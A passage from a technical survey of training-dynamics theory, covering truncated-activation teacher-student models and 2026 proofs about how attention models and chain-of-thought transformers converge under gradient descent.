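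The remedy is to truncate the activation in both teacher and student, making it constant once z² exceeds some level M, so that no single label can dominate. For large M and n at least a constant times M⁴d, the relevant matrix has a gap between its two largest eigenvalues at every setting of the weights. Every stationary point other than a top eigenvector therefore has an unstable direction, and training from almost every starting point ends close to the teacher. One-pass training still needs order d log d samples, because the truncated activation still has information exponent 2, but reusing the data removes the logarithmic factor.

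This argument does not bound the training time, since the errors in the matrix are far larger than the initial overlap. Kovačević and colleagues obtain a bound by switching to the squared error and starting from weights of length d^(−15). While the weights are that small, each step multiplies them by almost exactly the same matrix, I + ηA. The top eigenvector of A is at a small angle to the teacher, and the component of w along it grows faster than the components along the other eigenvectors. The errors of constant size do not prevent this, because they are the same at every step and the top eigenvector already includes their effect.

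After on the order of (log d)/η steps, the angle is small and the length has reached ¼. The empirical loss itself is then one-point convex around the teacher, and the weights converge to the teacher exponentially. In experiments with n = 10d, the number of steps needed to reach a given overlap grew in proportion to log d, as the theorem predicts. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues simulated the squared error without truncation. In that case, the landscape near the teacher remains highly non-convex at a fixed ratio n/d, and no one has yet proved that plain gradient descent recovers the teacher exactly.

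## Phase analyses of attention models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of vectors called *tokens* and mix them by *attention*. Attention multiplies trainable matrices together, and these products create stationary points, as products of weights do in ReLU networks. Several 2026 papers therefore apply phase arguments to small attention models, mostly with Gaussian inputs and the population loss.

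### One attention layer

Let the columns of a matrix X be D tokens x₁, …, x_D. A one-layer attention model outputs at position i

f(X)ᵢ = V Σⱼ sⱼᵢxⱼ.

Here V is the *value matrix*, and the attention weights sⱼᵢ determine how much position i takes from position j. A *key-query matrix* W assigns a score to each pair of positions. The *softmax* function exponentiates the scores at each position and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights at each position are positive and add up to 1.

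Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the scores directly as weights. Each term in the output then has one entry of V and one entry of W as factors, so the gradient is zero when both matrices are zero, as it is for a neuron whose input and output weights are both zero. This point is usually a strict saddle.

With a softmax, equal scores give every position the weight 1/D, so V can have a non-zero gradient even when V and W are both zero. However, many transformers split W into a product of query and key matrices, which have zero gradient when both are zero. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) studies such a model with initial weights of order ε. The first stage lasts a time of order ln(1/ε). During it, the other weights grow mainly along one direction while the query and key matrices stay of order ε.

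The softmax also slows training when it saturates, because the derivative of a weight s with respect to its own score is s(1 − s), which is tiny when s is close to 0 or 1.

### The value matrix learns before the attention

*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher of the form V\*XS\*. Each column of S\* has K entries equal to 1/K and zeros elsewhere, so the teacher averages K tokens at each position. One example is a convolutional layer with average pooling. The student's scores depend only on position, and both of its matrices start at zero. The theorem also allows a ReLU or leaky ReLU on the output, but the equations are simplest without one.

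Without that activation, the loss has no stationary point at finite weights. The gradient in V is zero only if V = cV\* for some c > 0, because all attention weights are positive. The gradient in the scores is then zero only if every entry of S\* − cS equals (1 − c)/D. Together these conditions give c = 1 and S = S\*, but a softmax cannot produce S\* at finite scores because S\* contains zeros. Training can therefore only approach a solution as the scores grow without limit. A risk remains if training starts with the softmax saturated on the wrong positions.

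Zhang and colleagues prove by induction that V stays a multiple cV\* throughout training, and that the K correct tokens at each position always share one weight, as do the others. Let q be the total weight on the correct tokens, and ‖V\*‖² the sum of the squared entries of V\*. The excess loss is then

L = (D‖V\*‖²/2)[(1 − cq)²/K + c²(1 − q)²/(D − K)].

While the attention is still uniform, gradient flow gives dc/dt = 1 − c, so V approaches V\* within a few units of time. The attention moves much more slowly. Let a be the score of a correct token minus that of an incorrect one. If c takes its best value for the current q, then

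da/dt = (‖V\*‖²/(K(D − K)²)) / (e^(−a) + re^a)², with r = K/(D − K).

The table shows the resulting run for D = 36, K = 4 and ‖V\*‖ = 1.

| Time | Weight on correct tokens, q | c | Loss relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 2,300 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 3,800 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 6,200 | 0.50 | 1.78 | 0.11 |
| 38,000 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 0.008 |
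| 172,000 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.0015 |

The velocity is small during the long plateau after time 5 because each attention weight has little effect when 36 tokens share the total, not because of a saddle. The value matrix overshoots its target, which compensates for the thinly spread attention, then returns to the target as q approaches 1.

Starting with equal scores avoids a much longer plateau. If the correct tokens started with scores 5 lower than the rest, e^(−a) would be about 150, and the first stretch would take about 22,000 times as long. If the output has a ReLU, starting at V = 0 also requires treating the ReLU's slope at zero as positive, a convention some single-neuron proofs use.

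Late in training, the saturating softmax slows convergence, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the excess loss falls like 1/T after T steps. The reduced equations give the same rate, with a loss of about KD²/(4t) at time t. The theorem gives a larger expression, KD⁴/(ηT) for step size η, with a matching lower bound. That expression can't be right over the whole range the theorem covers, since at the earliest times it would exceed the initial loss of D‖V\*‖²/(2K).

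In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the student's value matrix reached a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the teacher's. The attention failed to learn the correct weights for patches at the edges of the images. These patches are almost blank, so they provide almost no gradient.

### A threshold in multi-step reasoning

In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train attention models to find a vector θ\* from examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) in the input. The model outputs a series of estimates of θ\*, each of which becomes input for the next step. This is a simple form of *chain of thought*, in which a model generates intermediate steps before its answer. The training targets are the successive iterates of gradient descent on the examples, with θ\* itself as the last target.

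For linear labels yⱼ = θ\*·xⱼ, they adapt a theorem by Huang, Wang and Lee. If the relevant blocks are multiples a and b of the identity, one step of the model maps an estimate θ to

θ + aS(bθ − θ\*),

where S is the average of xⱼxⱼᵀ. Gradient descent with step size η corresponds to a = −η and b = 1. The coefficient −1 of θ\* comes from a key-query entry that the proof freezes. Freezing it removes the stationary point at a = b = 0, because a can now move on its own.

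For a long chain and S close to the identity, there is another stationary point at a = 0 and b = (2 − η)/(1 − η), or b ≈ 2.7 when η = 0.4. This point is a strict saddle, where the model just repeats its last estimate. The theorem assumes that training starts with a < 0 and b ≤ ½, well away from the saddle.

For quadratic labels yⱼ = (θ\*·xⱼ)², the model must perform phase retrieval. Li and colleagues use three attention heads (parallel attention operations), with squared or cubed scores instead of a softmax. The heads share one value block and one key-query block in fixed proportions. Both blocks start as multiples of the identity, with eigenvalues λ_V and λ_K, and gradient descent corresponds to λ_V = λ_K = 1.

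After a few steps of the chain, the target estimates are almost equal to θ\*. Most targets in a long chain therefore require the model to leave θ\* unchanged. With many examples, the error at these steps is proportional to

g = λ_Vλ_K(1 − λ_K²).

Gradient flow on ½g² shows where the theorem's starting conditions come from:

dλ_K/dt = −gλ_V(1 − 3λ_K²),

dλ_V/dt = −gλ_K(1 − λ_K²).

Take both eigenvalues positive and λ_K below 1. If λ_K starts above 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, it rises towards 1. Below this threshold it falls towards zero, where the model again repeats its last estimate. But λ_V shrinks in either case, and if it reaches zero first, λ_K stops short of 1. Dividing one equation by the other shows that

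λ_V² − λ_K²/3 + (2/9)ln(3λ_K² − 1)

stays constant above the threshold. For λ_V to be still positive when λ_K reaches 1, its initial value must therefore satisfy

λ_V² > (λ_K² − 1)/3 + (2/9)ln(2/(3λ_K² − 1)).

Li and colleagues assume this condition with a small margin. λ_V must start above 0.39 if λ_K starts at 0.7, and above 0.71 if λ_K starts at 0.6. Once λ_K is near 1, the first few steps of the chain, where the estimates still differ from θ\*, bring λ_V to 1.

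The theorem avoids the hardest part of phase retrieval by assuming that its chain starts at α₀θ\*, with α₀ between ¾ and 1. The first estimate therefore already has exactly the right direction, away from the saddles that delay ordinary phase retrieval, which lie in directions perpendicular to the target.

### Two stages with auxiliary parameters

Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, study linear attention on the same task with linear labels. In the first training stage, the model imitates gradient descent and receives the correct previous estimates as input at each step. In the second, it receives its own previous estimates instead, and the target at every step is the true vector.

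The weights start at zero except for blocks set by two constants. The proof also freezes one block at zero. Under gradient flow, most blocks stay at zero and the others keep a simple form. For inputs of dimension 16 and a chain of 24 steps, this reduces the 6,728 weights to 653 free numbers.

The losses depend on these numbers through products, which Cai and Cao treat as *auxiliary parameters*. As a function of these parameters, each loss satisfies a PL inequality, so neither has a spurious stationary point. A loss can still have one as a function of the actual weights, at points where the derivatives of the products with respect to those weights are zero.

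For a single product of weights θ = vw, the squared gradient with respect to v and w equals (v² + w²) times the squared derivative with respect to θ, by the chain rule. A PL inequality in θ therefore carries over to the weights with its constant multiplied by v² + w², and the inequality fails only at v = w = 0.

For the full model, Cai and Cao prove that the products respond strongly enough only after an initial time that grows more slowly than any power of the dimension d. The first stage of training therefore has two phases. In the first, the weights leave the region near the degenerate points, and in the second, the loss falls exponentially.

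In the second stage, the proven PL constant shrinks roughly as 1/τ, where τ is training time. The proof therefore gives power-law rather than exponential convergence, because dL/dτ ≤ −αL/τ implies only that L falls at least as fast as τ^(−α). The first stage also provides a safe starting point. In every test that skipped it and started from random weights, the gradients overflowed.

By the end of training, the later steps of the chain closely match those of the heavy-ball method, but lag one step behind. The heavy-ball method adds a multiple of the previous move to each gradient step and converges faster than the original teacher. Each estimate is a polynomial in S applied to θ\*, and the heavy-ball method with the best coefficients produces the best such polynomial of each degree.

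The theorem applies only to very short chains, of length proportional to (ln d)^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality were 1, the 24 steps in the experiments would require ln d of about 330,000. Yet the experiments, with d = 12 and 16, showed a close match to the heavy-ball method.

### What the special starts leave out

Zhang and colleagues reduce training to three scalars, and Li and colleagues reduce it to two eigenvalues. Both reductions use symmetric families of weights that have zero volume among all settings of the weights, so an ordinary random start lies outside them. The proofs do not cover perturbations that break the symmetry, so they do not show that a run starting near one of these families stays near it. Such perturbations can grow in two-layer networks, as they do when two identical neurons separate.

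Experiments suggest that the families do not arise only because of the chosen starting point. Cai and Cao also trained with the Adam optimiser from small random weights, with no frozen blocks, and the weights developed roughly the predicted block form. Zhang and colleagues found that when tokens and positions could both influence the scores, training mostly changed the blocks that their simplified model keeps. The tasks are simple, however, and the results do not determine how large the basin of attraction is.

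Initialization can also determine which pattern a model learns first. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) assumes that the initial weights overlap with one pattern at least as much as with any other. It then uses a barrier argument to show that the reduced flow stays inside a suitable region, and the flow converges to a point aligned with that pattern alone.

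Other proofs rely on the training schedule or on bounds that must hold for a certain time. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) starts from uniform attention. The first step changes the output layer, and a large second step separates the attention scores. The attention then stays fixed while training solves a convex problem in the output layer. For input dimension 10 and an accuracy parameter of 0.1, the bound on the score gap requires a second step size of more than 2,400. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) follows three attention scalars and assumes a lower bound on a probability up to a time chosen later in the proof.

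### Deeper models

Composing layers breaks the convexity that Chizat and Bach's theorem depends on. A single attention layer with infinitely many heads still has this convexity, with heads in place of neurons. In a deeper model, one layer changes the inputs to the next, so the output is no longer linear in the distribution of heads.

For a single layer, Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, add noise to the training dynamics, which is equivalent to adding an entropy term to the loss. They prove that training then converges exponentially to the global optimum of this modified loss if the relevant distributions satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality. This optimum generally differs from that of the original loss.

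For deep transformers, they prove only local convergence, at an exponential rate. The theorem assumes that the *neural tangent kernel* has no eigenvalue close to zero. This kernel is the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the model's outputs on different examples. The assumption implies a PL inequality and so excludes spurious stationary points from the region the theorem covers. The theorem does not show that training from an ordinary initialization enters this region.

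Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, reach a similar limit with a continuous-depth model. Their convergence results assume a local PL inequality or similar conditions on the loss, and they state that these conditions do not follow from the transformer architecture alone.
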